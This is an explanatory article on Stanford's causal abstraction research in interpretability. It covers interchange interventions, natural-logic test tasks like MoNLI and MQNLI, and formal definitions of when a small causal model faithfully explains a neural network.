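# Stanford's causal abstraction program for interpreting neural networks

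## Background: networks as causal systems and the group that studied them so

Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model, proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and then makes matching changes to both to see whether the effects match. Atticus Geiger, then a doctoral student in linguistics at Stanford University, began developing the method for language models around 2020 with the linguist Christopher Potts. The philosopher Thomas Icard, the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman and the computer scientist Zhengxuan Wu soon joined them. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior by identifying the algorithms inside it.

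The group wants such a test because people who ask for an explanation of an AI model usually want to know whether it treats all groups of people fairly or is safe to deploy. A printout of the model's arithmetic is accurate but doesn't answer either question, while a plausible explanation in everyday terms might answer both but be false of the model. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, the group's account for general readers, therefore calls for methods that are provably faithful to the low-level details but use higher-level concepts.

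### Networks, causal models and interventions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A sentence, for example, enters as lists of numbers, or vectors. The network multiplies these by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through simple functions. It repeats this in layers, each taking the previous layer's results as its input. The number that a single unit (a neuron) produces on a given input is its activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. The Stanford group's early experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In BERT, every word of the input has its own vector of activations at each of 12 layers, so a layer and a word together specify a location in the network.

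*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the second. The model is deterministic, and it can have any number of variables, representing anything. A three-line program fits this definition, and so does a network with billions of neurons, in which each neuron is a variable and its weighted sum is part of its mechanism. Researchers can therefore compare a program and a network in the same terms.

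An intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and leaves every other mechanism alone, so everything downstream recomputes from the new value. This differs from observing the variable take that value on its own. A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down does not cause rain. Interventions give a definite meaning to counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Wu and six co-authors adopt the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock's view that to have a certain causal structure is to satisfy a number of counterfactual statements about interventions. On that view, "this network adds the first two numbers before the third" is shorthand for a long list of predictions that can each be checked.

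### Why a network suits causal study

Geiger (2023), in the conference talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, compared neural networks to hurricanes and brains because all three have a very large number of small, densely connected variables. In this view, understanding any of them means grouping these variables into a few larger ones without misdescribing the system.

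A researcher studying a neural network can record every activation, run the same input again, change one number and see exactly what follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes networks as "completely closed and controlled systems". Researchers in other fields have less access to what they study. A neuroscientist records from a small fraction of a brain's cells, and an economist cannot rerun a recession with another interest rate. A doctor cannot both give a drug to a patient and withhold it, and much of the statistics of cause and effect exists to work around that last problem.

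Geiger and colleagues observe in the 2023 paper that vectors, weights and activation functions account for every aspect of a model's behaviour, so in one sense the causal explanation is already complete. But this account gives nobody any understanding. The group wants descriptions that are short enough to grasp and still true of the details, and they borrow a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision. Between the biochemistry of a brain and its outward behaviour, Marr placed an algorithmic level, which consists of the steps by which the system gets from input to output. The group wants to describe networks at that level. Because access to a network is perfect, they think such descriptions should face "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

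Perfect access lets researchers set an activation to any value, including values the network never produces. The network's behaviour at those values may reveal little about how it normally works. The group's main tool, the interchange intervention, limits this problem by setting part of the network to the value that the same part has when the network processes another real input. Many researchers call this activation patching.

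### A network that adds three numbers

The 2021 paper introduces the method with an imaginary network that receives three digits, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. Correct answers do not show how the network computes the sum. It could add x and y first and then z, add y and z first and then x, or add all three in one step.

Suppose the hypothesis is the first of these. As a causal model, it has two intermediate variables, S₁ = x + y and W = z, and an output S₁ + W. Suppose also that S₁ corresponds to the activations at location L₁ in the network, and W to those at location L₂.

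To test the claim about L₁, we use (1, 2, 3) as the base input, which the network processes, and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, which supplies a replacement value. Without intervention, the network outputs 6 for the base and 15 for the source. We first run the network on the source and record the activations at L₁. Then we run it on the base, replace the activations at L₁ with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The same operation on the causal model sets S₁ to 4 + 5 = 9 and leaves W at 3, so the model outputs 12. If L₁ plays the role of S₁, the network must also output 12, which it doesn't output for either input alone.

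Wrong answers would also be informative. An output of 6 would suggest that nothing downstream depends on L₁. An output of 15 would suggest that L₁ already held the full sum. An output of 9, which is 4 + 2 + 3, would suggest that L₁ held only x.

A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, though. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 1, 6), the first two digits add up to 3 in both, so the prediction is 6 whether L₁ matters or not. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every base and every source. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. They require the same of L₂, where copying from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) should produce 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. If everything matches, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that aligned interventions on the two always have matching effects.

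L₁ could still contain a trace of z despite this result. In a densely connected network, L₁ probably receives some input from all three digits, and its activations may well correlate with the third. But copying L₁ from the source also copies any trace of the source's 6, and the output is still 12. The rest of the network therefore doesn't use that trace, so the causal model can leave out the arrow from z to S₁. This is how a causal model with only a few arrows can be true of a network where nearly everything is connected to everything else.

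### Information that the network does not use

Researchers often investigate what a location in a network represents by training a probe, a classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations there. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network to show that such information can be present without affecting the network's output.

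The network again adds three digits, now called i, j and k, which enter as plain numbers. It has three neurons between input and output, with input weights W₁ = (1, 1, 0), W₂ = (1, 1, 1) and W₃ = (0, 0, 1). The output is the sum of their activations, weighted by w = (0, 1, 0). The table shows the calculation for the two inputs from before.

| Neuron | Input weights | Value | On (1, 2, 3) | On (4, 5, 6) | Output weight | Output for (1, 2, 3) after copying this neuron from (4, 5, 6) |
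|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | i + j | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | (1, 1, 1) | i + j + k | 6 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Third | (0, 0, 1) | k | 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The first neuron's activation equals i + j and the third's equals k, so a probe could read both values with almost no training. But both neurons have an output weight of zero, and the answer comes entirely from the second neuron, which adds all three digits at once. Someone who relied on probes would find both intermediate variables of the hypothesis above and wrongly conclude that the network adds the first two digits, keeps the third aside and then combines them. One interchange intervention is enough to show the mistake. Copying the first neuron's activation from source to base leaves the output at 6, but the hypothesis predicts 12.

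This network was built by hand, so it does not show how often trained networks contain information they do not use. But it shows that even a probe's perfect success is not enough to prove that a network uses the information the probe found. Probing can still help researchers decide where to look, because a network cannot use information it does not contain.

This objection applies less to attribution methods, another common family of tools, which score each part of a network for its contribution to the output. Geiger and colleagues grant that integrated gradients, one of the best-known attribution methods, measures causal effects. But they argue in the first version of the 2021 paper that a single number gives too little information. A high score for L₁ would show that L₁ matters to the sum, but not that it represents x + y or what the network combines it with.

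### The three-stage procedure

The 2021 paper turns the example into a general procedure, which it calls causal abstraction analysis.

1. Form a hypothesis, by writing a causal model that might explain the network's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues expected many candidates to come from linguistics and cognitive science, and took their own from natural logic, a theory of how inferences follow from the wording of sentences.
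2. Search for an alignment, meaning a pairing of each variable in the causal model with a part of the network.
3. Verify the alignment with interchange interventions on the network and the causal model.

In practice the second and third stages happen together, because every candidate alignment needs its own round of interventions. In the addition network, the inputs and the output have obvious places, so only S₁ and W must be located. In a real language model, any location could be the right one for any variable, and nobody can test them all. For BERT, Geiger and colleagues tested only dozens of locations per variable, chosen according to the words the variable concerns.

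A failure is therefore hard to interpret, because the proposed algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but stored somewhere the search didn't look. The procedure also doesn't generate hypotheses, so it cannot find an algorithm that nobody has proposed.

### People and works, 2020 to 2026

The program grew out of research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Geiger wrote his Stanford undergraduate thesis in 2019 on whether models that perform this task can reason by natural logic. That September he began a doctorate in linguistics with Potts and Icard as advisers. In November 2020 he, Kyle Richardson and Potts published the study of inference models that later papers credit with introducing the interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* followed in June 2021.

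In December 2021, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* used interchange interventions to train a network towards a chosen causal model, whereas the earlier work had only examined finished networks. Geiger's dissertation, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, calls these two uses of the method the training mode and the analysis mode. In March 2023, Geiger, Wu, Potts, Icard and Goodman released *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which used learning to replace much of the trial and error in the alignment search. Later that year, Wu and Geiger led a study that applied the approach to Alpaca, a much larger language model than BERT.

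Geiger and colleagues submitted the theory paper, *Causal Abstraction*, to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2023, and the journal published it in May 2025. Four of its eleven authors list the Pr(Ai)²R Group as their affiliation, and the other seven list Stanford. Geiger started the group, whose name stands for Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research, as a remote non-profit in October 2023. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, recommended $737,000 over two years for the group's research, open course materials and a mentorship program.

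In 2024 Wu, Geiger and colleagues released pyvene, an open-source library for running interventions. Two 2025 papers moved towards comparing methods and using them. AxBench benchmarks methods for steering language models, and a study by Jing Huang, Junyi Tao, Icard, Diyi Yang and Potts examines how to predict models' behavior on unfamiliar inputs. ML Anthology, a bibliographic index, lists two more papers for 2026, on how language models keep track of characters' beliefs and of which items in a text belong together. Geiger is the last author of both, with no co-authors from the original Stanford group.

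Several of the original members now work partly or wholly outside Stanford. Wu completed his doctorate in computer science in 2026 and is at Google DeepMind. Goodman announced in January 2026 that he had co-founded an AI lab called humans&, and Stanford still lists him as a professor of psychology and of computer science. Icard holds a chair in philosophy at Stanford, with a courtesy appointment in computer science, but is spending the 2026–27 academic year at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Potts is a professor of linguistics at Stanford and, by courtesy, of computer science.

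Geiger is at Goodfire too, according to the staff list of a Stanford interpretability course he taught with Icard, Huang and Amir Zur in spring 2026, though his website still describes him as head of the Pr(Ai)²R Group. He has recently studied the shapes that concepts take inside a network. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), he and his co-authors argue that many concepts lie along curves, and that moving activations in a straight line can push a model into incoherent states.

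## Writing a hypothesis as a causal model

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, a researcher must first write the algorithm as a causal model, in enough detail to predict the result of any intervention. The task fixes the inputs and the output, so the hypothesis is about the variables between them.

The Stanford group took its first hypotheses from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to describe meaning. For some kinds of inference, semanticists had already worked out which intermediate results lead to the right answer, so the group did not have to guess the variables. It could also generate many sentences and be sure of the correct labels. The group knew the field well, as Icard had been publishing on the relevant logic since at least 2012.

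### Natural logic and monotonicity

A system for natural language inference gives each pair of sentences one of three labels: "entailment" if the second follows from the first, "contradiction" if the first rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers call the first sentence the premise and the second the hypothesis, though "conclusion" is less confusing in a text that also discusses scientific hypotheses.

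One way to solve the task is to translate both sentences into formal logic and look for a proof. Natural logic instead works on the sentences in their original wording. In *A Brief History of Natural Logic* (2007), the logician Johan van Benthem traces the idea to Aristotle and to medieval rules about when one word may replace another. He and others revived it in the 1980s, and he wrote the history at the invitation of computational linguists at Stanford.

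Its central concept is monotonicity. "Dog" entails "animal", because every dog is an animal, so "Rosa owns a dog" entails "Rosa owns an animal". Adding "not" reverses the direction, so "Rosa does not own an animal" entails "Rosa does not own a dog", but not the other way around, since she may own a cat.

*Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) gives the general definition of monotonicity. In its notation, a ≤ b means that a entails b or is more specific than b. A function f is monotone if a ≤ b guarantees f(a) ≤ f(b), and antitone if a ≤ b guarantees f(b) ≤ f(a). "Not" is antitone. A quantifier such as "every" takes two arguments, a noun and a predicate, and can be monotone in one and antitone in the other.

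| Quantifier | Noun | Predicate | Example for the noun (for "most", the predicate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| every | antitone | monotone | Every animal sleeps, so every dog sleeps |
| some | monotone | monotone | Some dog sleeps, so some animal sleeps |
| no | antitone | antitone | No animal sleeps, so no dog sleeps |
| not every | monotone | antitone | Not every dog sleeps, so not every animal sleeps |
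| most | neither | monotone | Most dogs run, so most dogs move |

To find the direction of entailment at any word, one marks the whole sentence with a plus, carries the sign down the grammatical tree and flips it at every antitone position, so two flips cancel out. Icard and Moss's sentence "No aardvark without a keen sense of smell can find food" entails the same sentence with "keen" removed, because "without" reverses the direction and "no" reverses it back.

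In *Natural Logic for Textual Inference*, MacCartney and Manning (2007) built the first computer system that used these ideas to judge inferences between texts. Their 2009 paper, *An extended model of natural logic*, broke each inference into single edits. The system predicts a relation between the words in each edit, carries that relation up the sentence's tree and joins the results across edits. It uses seven relations, including equivalence (couch and sofa), entailment (crow and bird), reverse entailment (bird and crow) and alternation, where the terms exclude each other (cat and dog). Because the system computes the relation between two words as an explicit intermediate result, a researcher can look for that relation inside a neural network.

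### The MoNLI program

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) reduced the theory to one noun and one possible negation. To build their dataset, MoNLI, they took sentences from SNLI, an existing inference dataset, and replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one from the lexical database WordNet. For example, they changed "plants" to "flowers" in "The three children are not holding plants". They discarded results that sounded unnatural.

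Each replacement yields two examples, because either sentence can be the premise. Here the sentence about plants entails the one about flowers, while the reverse order is neutral. MoNLI has 2,678 examples, split evenly between the two labels. The noun falls under "not" in 1,202 of them and outside its scope in the other 1,476.

A short program, which Geiger and colleagues call INFER, solves all of them:

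1. Look up the relation between the two nouns and store it as *lexrel*. The value is "forward" if the premise's noun is the more specific one and "reverse" if it is the more general one.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the opposite of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

A returned value of "forward" means entailment, and "reverse" means neutral.

As a causal model, this program has five variables: three inputs (the premise's noun, the conclusion's noun, and whether "not" is present), *lexrel*, and the output. Arrows run from the two nouns to *lexrel*, and from *lexrel* and the negation variable to the output. The missing arrows are also part of the hypothesis. Negation has no arrow to *lexrel*, so the stored relation between "plants" and "flowers" must be the same with or without "not". The nouns have no direct arrow to the output, so they can affect it only through *lexrel*.

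Suppose the base input is the pair about plants and flowers, where *lexrel* is "reverse" and "not" turns it into entailment. The source input is "Rosa owns a dog" and "Rosa owns an animal", where *lexrel* is "forward" and the label is also entailment. If we copy the source's *lexrel* into the base, "not" turns "forward" into "reverse" and the output becomes neutral. The hypothesis therefore predicts a label that neither input has on its own.

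### Programs and theories of causation

Treating INFER as a causal model requires a definition of changing a variable in a running program. Geiger and colleagues credit this definition to Icard's 2017 paper *From Programs to Causal Models*. It defines an intervention as holding chosen variables at chosen values throughout the run and blocking any instruction that would overwrite them. Icard's test for whether one variable directly causes another is the same as the test for a parent in a causal model. Applying it to every pair of variables produces the arrows, so the program determines them rather than the person drawing them. The arrows are obvious for a program as short as INFER, but Icard proves that no general procedure can find them for every program.

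He also shows that the order of steps can matter. In his example, Alf is in trouble, and Bea and Cam each check once whether the other is already on the way, then set off if not. With no further intervention, both go. But if we fix "Bea goes" as true from the start, Cam sees her and stays at home. This cannot happen in standard causal models built from equations. If Alf's trouble leads both of them to go in such a model, then Cam must still go when we fix both Alf's trouble and Bea's going.

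The conflict arises because the program uses one variable for two moments, when Cam looks and when Bea finally sets off. The Stanford group's later work assumes that causal models have no loops, so a hypothesis like this one needs a separate variable for each moment. Similarly, if a program has a counter or a running total, its causal model needs a new variable each time the program overwrites the value.

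The idea of intervention is older than its application to programs. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed the mathematics of intervention. The group uses it unchanged on both networks and small models. Pearl's 2001 work on direct and indirect effects also contains the idea behind the interchange intervention.

Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, make the change, and compute the consequences. A deterministic network with a known input has no hidden circumstances to infer, so only the last two steps are needed.

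Two other philosophers give reasons to count the results as explanations. James Woodward holds that explaining an event means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An accurate causal model of a network can be used to answer many such questions. Hitchcock's view of causal structure, which the group adopted in 2021, justifies concluding that the network has the hypothesized structure when the interventions match.

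In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard build on Woodward and treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanations have to be causal, and they don't argue for their own view at length. They don't define "algorithm" strictly, and accept automata, Python programs and even pseudocode as hypotheses, as long as someone can specify the variables and what it means to intervene on them.

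### MQNLI and its tree of variables

INFER has only one intermediate variable. A year before MoNLI, *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset with a much richer structure, which later papers call MQNLI (Multiply Quantified NLI). Every sentence follows one template: quantifier, adjective, noun, negation, adverb, verb, quantifier, adjective, noun. The adjectives, adverb and negation are optional. An example is "every silly professor sells not every book".

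The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and there are 100 words to choose from for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. The template allows more than 10²⁶ different examples. Words in the same position in the premise and the conclusion are either identical or unrelated, so a system needs almost no knowledge of vocabulary. The difficulty comes from how quantifiers, negations and modifiers combine.

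A tree-shaped natural logic model solves the task. It pairs up the premise and the conclusion word by word and computes the relation between the words in each pair. It then uses these to compute the relations between phrases, and finally the relation between the whole sentences. For a pair of quantifiers, it uses a table that converts the relation between the phrases below them into a relation between the larger phrases. For example, the relation of "animal" to "dog" is reverse entailment, and the table for "every" and "some" converts this into entailment, so "every animal sleeps" entails "some dog sleeps" (the dataset assumes that there are dogs). With "some animal" and "every dog", the relation stays reverse entailment.

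Geiger and colleagues labeled the examples by translating them into first-order logic and running the theorem prover Prover9. The group's 2021 paper instead attributes the labels to natural logic. The difference matters little in practice, because a simple learner that only fills in the tree's tables reproduces the labels perfectly.

Their definition of a fair test also uses that learner, which knows the shape of the tree and memorizes the output for each combination of inputs it sees at each node. A training set is fair if the learner can solve the whole task after training on it, which it can do if the set contains every combination of inputs that each node can receive. If the training set is unfair, a network might fail only because the data did not determine the answer.

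They illustrate the definition with eight small formulas of the form "p implies q" or "p implies not-q", where p and q are each true (T) or false (F). Four of them make a fair training set:

- T implies F
- T implies not-F
- F implies not-T
- F implies T

These show "not" applied to both truth values, and "implies" applied to all four combinations. The formula "T implies not-T" is missing, but the learner can work it out. The third formula shows that not-T is F, and the first shows the value of "T implies F".

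The test is hard when the training set contains only the combinations that fairness requires. Geiger and colleagues sampled 500,000 training examples under this restriction and tested six networks on new combinations. Four standard designs scored between 47 and 54 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Two networks with the tree built into their architecture reached 80 and 90 percent. BERT, which has no built-in tree, later reached 88 percent.

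Fairness also requires labels for the phrases inside each sentence, since the learner must be given the output at every node. The networks were therefore trained directly on the quantities that the group later looked for inside BERT. Finding them there is less surprising than it would be in a network trained only on whole-sentence labels.

### Choosing variables that separate rival hypotheses

Any task has more than one correct algorithm. An alternative to INFER could deal with negation first. It swaps the two nouns if "not" is present, then looks up the relation between them and returns it. This program labels every example in MoNLI correctly and, like INFER, has one intermediate variable with the values "forward" and "reverse". But this variable already takes the negation into account, while *lexrel* doesn't.

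Swapping the intermediate value can distinguish the two programs, but only with the right inputs. The base in this table is again the pair about plants and flowers, which contains "not" and has the label entailment.

| Source: premise, conclusion | Source's own label | INFER after the swap | Rival after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog, an animal | entailment | neutral | entailment |
| an animal, a dog | neutral | entailment | neutral |
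| not an animal, not a dog | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| not a dog, not an animal | neutral | neutral | neutral |

The programs disagree when exactly one of the two inputs contains "not", and agree in all other cases. Someone who tested only negated sentences could get a perfect result for INFER from a network that follows the rival program. In MoNLI, nearly half of ordered pairs differ in negation, so a random sample would reveal the difference. In a less balanced dataset, a researcher might have to select such pairs deliberately. It therefore helps to write down the most plausible rival before running any experiments and work out which swaps would distinguish it from the hypothesis.

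Swaps cannot rule out some rival hypotheses. A program could memorize the label for each pair of nouns, with and without "not". Copying the identities of both nouns from one input to another would then have the same effect as copying the relation between them, so INFER would still be an accurate, coarser description of the program. Testing on new words can expose the memorizing. Geiger and colleagues therefore divided the negated examples so that training used nouns such as "person" and "instrument", and the test used others, such as "dog" and "building". They considered success on this test weak evidence by itself, because no theorem connects good generalization to a particular internal structure. A researcher therefore needs both swaps and unfamiliar words to distinguish a general rule from a lookup table.

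For a larger hypothesis, such as the MQNLI tree, it helps to test one variable at a time. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues wrote a separate causal model for each node of the tree. Each model computes only the relation at its node and passes it on to the output. For example, the relation between the two object noun phrases depends on four words, an adjective and a noun from each sentence. They then made rival models by removing one or two of these words from the variable's parents, or by adding one from elsewhere in the sentences. If a rival matches the network just as well, the experiment has not shown that the variable depends on exactly those four words.

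## Defining when an algorithm explains a network

A small causal model such as INFER predicts the result of every intervention on its variables. Before calling the model an explanation of a network, a researcher needs to define when those predictions are true of the network. The Stanford group adapted its definition from a theory of how causal models that describe the same system at different levels of detail relate to each other. Other researchers had developed this theory with examples from medicine, climate science and elections.

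### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. In some trials, diets that raised it increased the risk of heart disease, while in others such diets reduced the risk. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the contradiction to the fact that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk. A causal model in which only the total matters cannot agree with one that separates LDL from HDL.

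Rubenstein and colleagues call their definition of agreement exact transformation. It uses two maps: τ translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one, and ω translates each permitted intervention. Every intervention on the simpler model must be the translation of at least one intervention on the detailed model. If one intervention extends another by setting further variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation. The simpler model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if translating an intervention with ω and running the simpler model always gives the same result as intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the outcome with τ. Rubenstein and colleagues compare probability distributions over outcomes, but for a deterministic network, comparing single states is enough.

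Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed in *Abstracting Causal Models* that this definition is too permissive, because whoever applies it can choose which interventions to permit and how to translate them. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are unconnected in another. In the copying model we permit only interventions on X₁, and in the unconnected model only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though only one contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern removed this freedom by letting τ determine which interventions correspond.

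The strictest of their definitions is constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable corresponds to its own cluster of low-level variables, no two clusters overlap, and the state of a cluster alone determines the value of its variable. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster, and the high-level model leaves these out. In one of their examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the high-level model includes only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, but setting only one vote does not, so that intervention has no high-level counterpart. Similarly, if a variable corresponds to 100 neurons, the definition doesn't constrain what happens when we change only 50 of them.

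Geiger and colleagues adopted constructive abstraction in 2021, partly because a cluster of neurons is a natural unit in a network that computes with vectors. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls it perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction.

### The central condition, checked on a small network

For a network L and a high-level model H, the condition is:

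τ(L[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x))

- x is an input to the network, and τ(x) is the same input in the terms of H. For INFER, x is a pair of sentences as vectors, and τ(x) is the two nouns and whether "not" is present.
- I ← i is an intervention that sets the activations I to the values i, where I is one or more complete clusters.
- τ(I ← i) is the matching intervention on H, such as setting *lexrel* to "reverse".
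- L[I ← i](x) is the full state of the network after it processes x under the intervention. The right-hand side is the state of H after the matching run.
- The outermost τ translates the network's resulting state, including its output, into values of H's variables.

One letter can stand for the translation of both states and interventions because the maps from clusters to variables determine both. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that has a translation. This includes the empty intervention, so H must also predict the network's ordinary outputs.

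In the 2025 journal paper, Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its three neurons compute:

- Y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = x₁ + x₂

The output is half their sum. For (7, 3), the neurons have the values 4, 0 and 10, so the output is 7.

Here are two hypotheses about how the network does this. The comparison model has a variable B that records whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, and it outputs x₁ if so and x₂ if not. The difference model has a variable D, the distance between the two numbers, and outputs ½(x₁ + x₂ + D). Both models give the right answer for every input. For each model, we align the intermediate variable (B or D) with the cluster {Y₁, Y₂} and ignore Y₃.

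Suppose the base input is (7, 3) and the source input is (2, 4). On the source, Y₁ is 0 and Y₂ is 2. If we copy these values into the base run, the network outputs ½(0 + 2 + 10) = 6. The comparison model receives the result that the second number is larger, so it outputs 3. The difference model receives D = 2 and outputs ½(7 + 3 + 2) = 6.

The comparison model is therefore not an abstraction of the network under this alignment. The difference model is, and we can prove it without testing every case. Let τ translate any values a and b of the two neurons into D = a + b. On real inputs, one of the neurons is always zero, so D equals the distance. If we set the neurons to a and b, and D to a + b, the network and the difference model both output ½(x₁ + x₂ + a + b).

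Geiger and colleagues present the comparison model as a constructive abstraction of this network, but the swap above violates their condition because the rest of the network uses the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂. The mistake is easy to make, since the comparison model gets every output right and anyone can read B from the neurons (Y₂ is zero exactly when x₁ is at least as large as x₂).

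### Approximate abstraction and graded faithfulness

Trained networks rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Most scientific models are also inexact, but they can still be useful, as the ideal gas law is for real gases. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure the largest distance between the two sides of the equation over all inputs and permitted interventions. If that distance is at most α, H is an α-approximate abstraction of L, and α = 0 gives the exact definition. They let the researcher choose how to measure distance, because people studying the same system may care about different errors.

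They also define versions that average over inputs, or over the different ways to carry out the same high-level intervention. For example, someone could in theory set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A worst-case measure counts this method as fully as ordinary heating, while an average can give it almost no weight.

The journal paper describes any such score in terms of three choices: how to measure similarity, how likely each intervention is, and how to combine the results into one number. For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, and the score is the average similarity.

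These choices affect the result. Suppose the inputs to the small network are whole numbers from 1 to 3, which gives nine inputs and 81 ordered pairs of base and source. The comparison model matches the network in 19 of the 81 swaps, so its IIA is 23 percent. Its average error is 0.64 and its worst error is 2. If we use each input only as its own source, the model's IIA rises to 100 percent, because the test then covers only ordinary behavior.

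Geiger and colleagues use this framework to define faithfulness as a matter of degree. They don't set a universal threshold, since a safety-critical use may require a perfect match on some inputs and tolerate errors on others. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report which interventions they sampled.

### Variables that share neurons

Constructive abstraction requires clusters that don't overlap, but a single neuron in a trained network often helps represent several concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The journal paper illustrates the problem with a network that receives two numbers, each 0 or 1, and checks whether both are 1. Two neurons store the numbers in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees:

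- Y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
- Y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Both neurons depend on both numbers. Suppose we want to change the stored value of x₁ to 0 and leave x₂ alone. If x₂ is 1, the neurons must become (0.34, 0.94), and if x₂ is 0 they must become (0, 0). No single pair of constants works in both cases, so an ordinary intervention cannot isolate x₁.

The paper's solution is a broader kind of intervention, the interventional, which turns a variable's old mechanism into a new one. Here, it lets the neurons compute as usual and then removes the contribution of x₁. Interventionals can turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so Geiger and colleagues single out sets of them that behave like ordinary interventions in two ways: interventions on different targets have the same effect in either order, and a later intervention on the same target erases the earlier one. Setting the tens digit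 to 4 meets both requirements, but flipping a bit fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value. They call a set that meets both requirements an intervention algebra.

This leads to a definition of the features that many interpretability researchers look for inside networks. Modular features are variables that we get by re-expressing the activations without losing information, and that we can set independently of one another. In the tilted network, rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees produces two such features, x₁ and x₂. Researchers in this field also call the re-expression an alignment map.

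Many researchers assume that linear maps such as rotations are always enough, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues leave this assumption out of the theory. They cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, and argue that researchers should test which maps are useful by experiment.

### Other methods in the same terms

The journal paper also redescribes many existing methods as tests of particular high-level models. One is causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through some component Z. We run the network on x but give Z the value it has on x′, and the resulting change in the output is the indirect effect. If the indirect effect always equals the total effect of replacing x with x′, the network has a high-level model in which the input affects the output only through Z.

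In concept erasure, a researcher removes information about a concept from the activations and observes what the network can no longer do. The corresponding high-level model has an input, an output and a switch that records whether the erasure took place. When the switch is on, the model makes a specified kind of mistake, such as giving wrong captions for pictures of dogs, and otherwise behaves as before. The erasure succeeds if the network matches this model. But because the model has no variable for the concept, even a perfect match shows only that the network uses the concept, not how it uses it.

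Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used at an earlier stage, to find candidate features, and don't identify the algorithm that uses them. An SAE's encoder turns activations into features, and its decoder turns the features back into activations. If the decoder restored the activations perfectly, the pair would be a lossless re-expression of the kind the theory requires. In practice some error always remains, so the SAE describes an approximation of the network. A researcher must still match the features to the variables of a hypothesis and test them with interventions.

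Activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a network's activations to change its behavior, also fits the framework. But the added vector can produce activations that no input would produce. Geiger and colleagues conclude that such experiments may reveal how to control a network's reasoning without revealing how it reasons.

Much of this is absent from the first version of the paper, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. There, Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) wrote about explainable AI in general and asked how to tell a faithful high-level explanation from a "just-so" story. High-level variables corresponded to sets of neurons, and the methods they redescribed included mediation analysis and one form of concept erasure, but not SAEs or steering. By 2025 the title included "A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability". The new version added interventionals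 and modular features, and presented the theory as a common language for the whole field. Faithfulness became one of several concepts for the theory to define.

In *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, a short survey written before the journal version came out, Zhang (2024) called the theory incomplete and objected that it mainly formalizes existing methods. The second criticism is fair for mediation analysis, where the theory adds new vocabulary but leaves the measurements unchanged. It is less fair for interventionals, which made it possible to define abstraction for concepts that share neurons.

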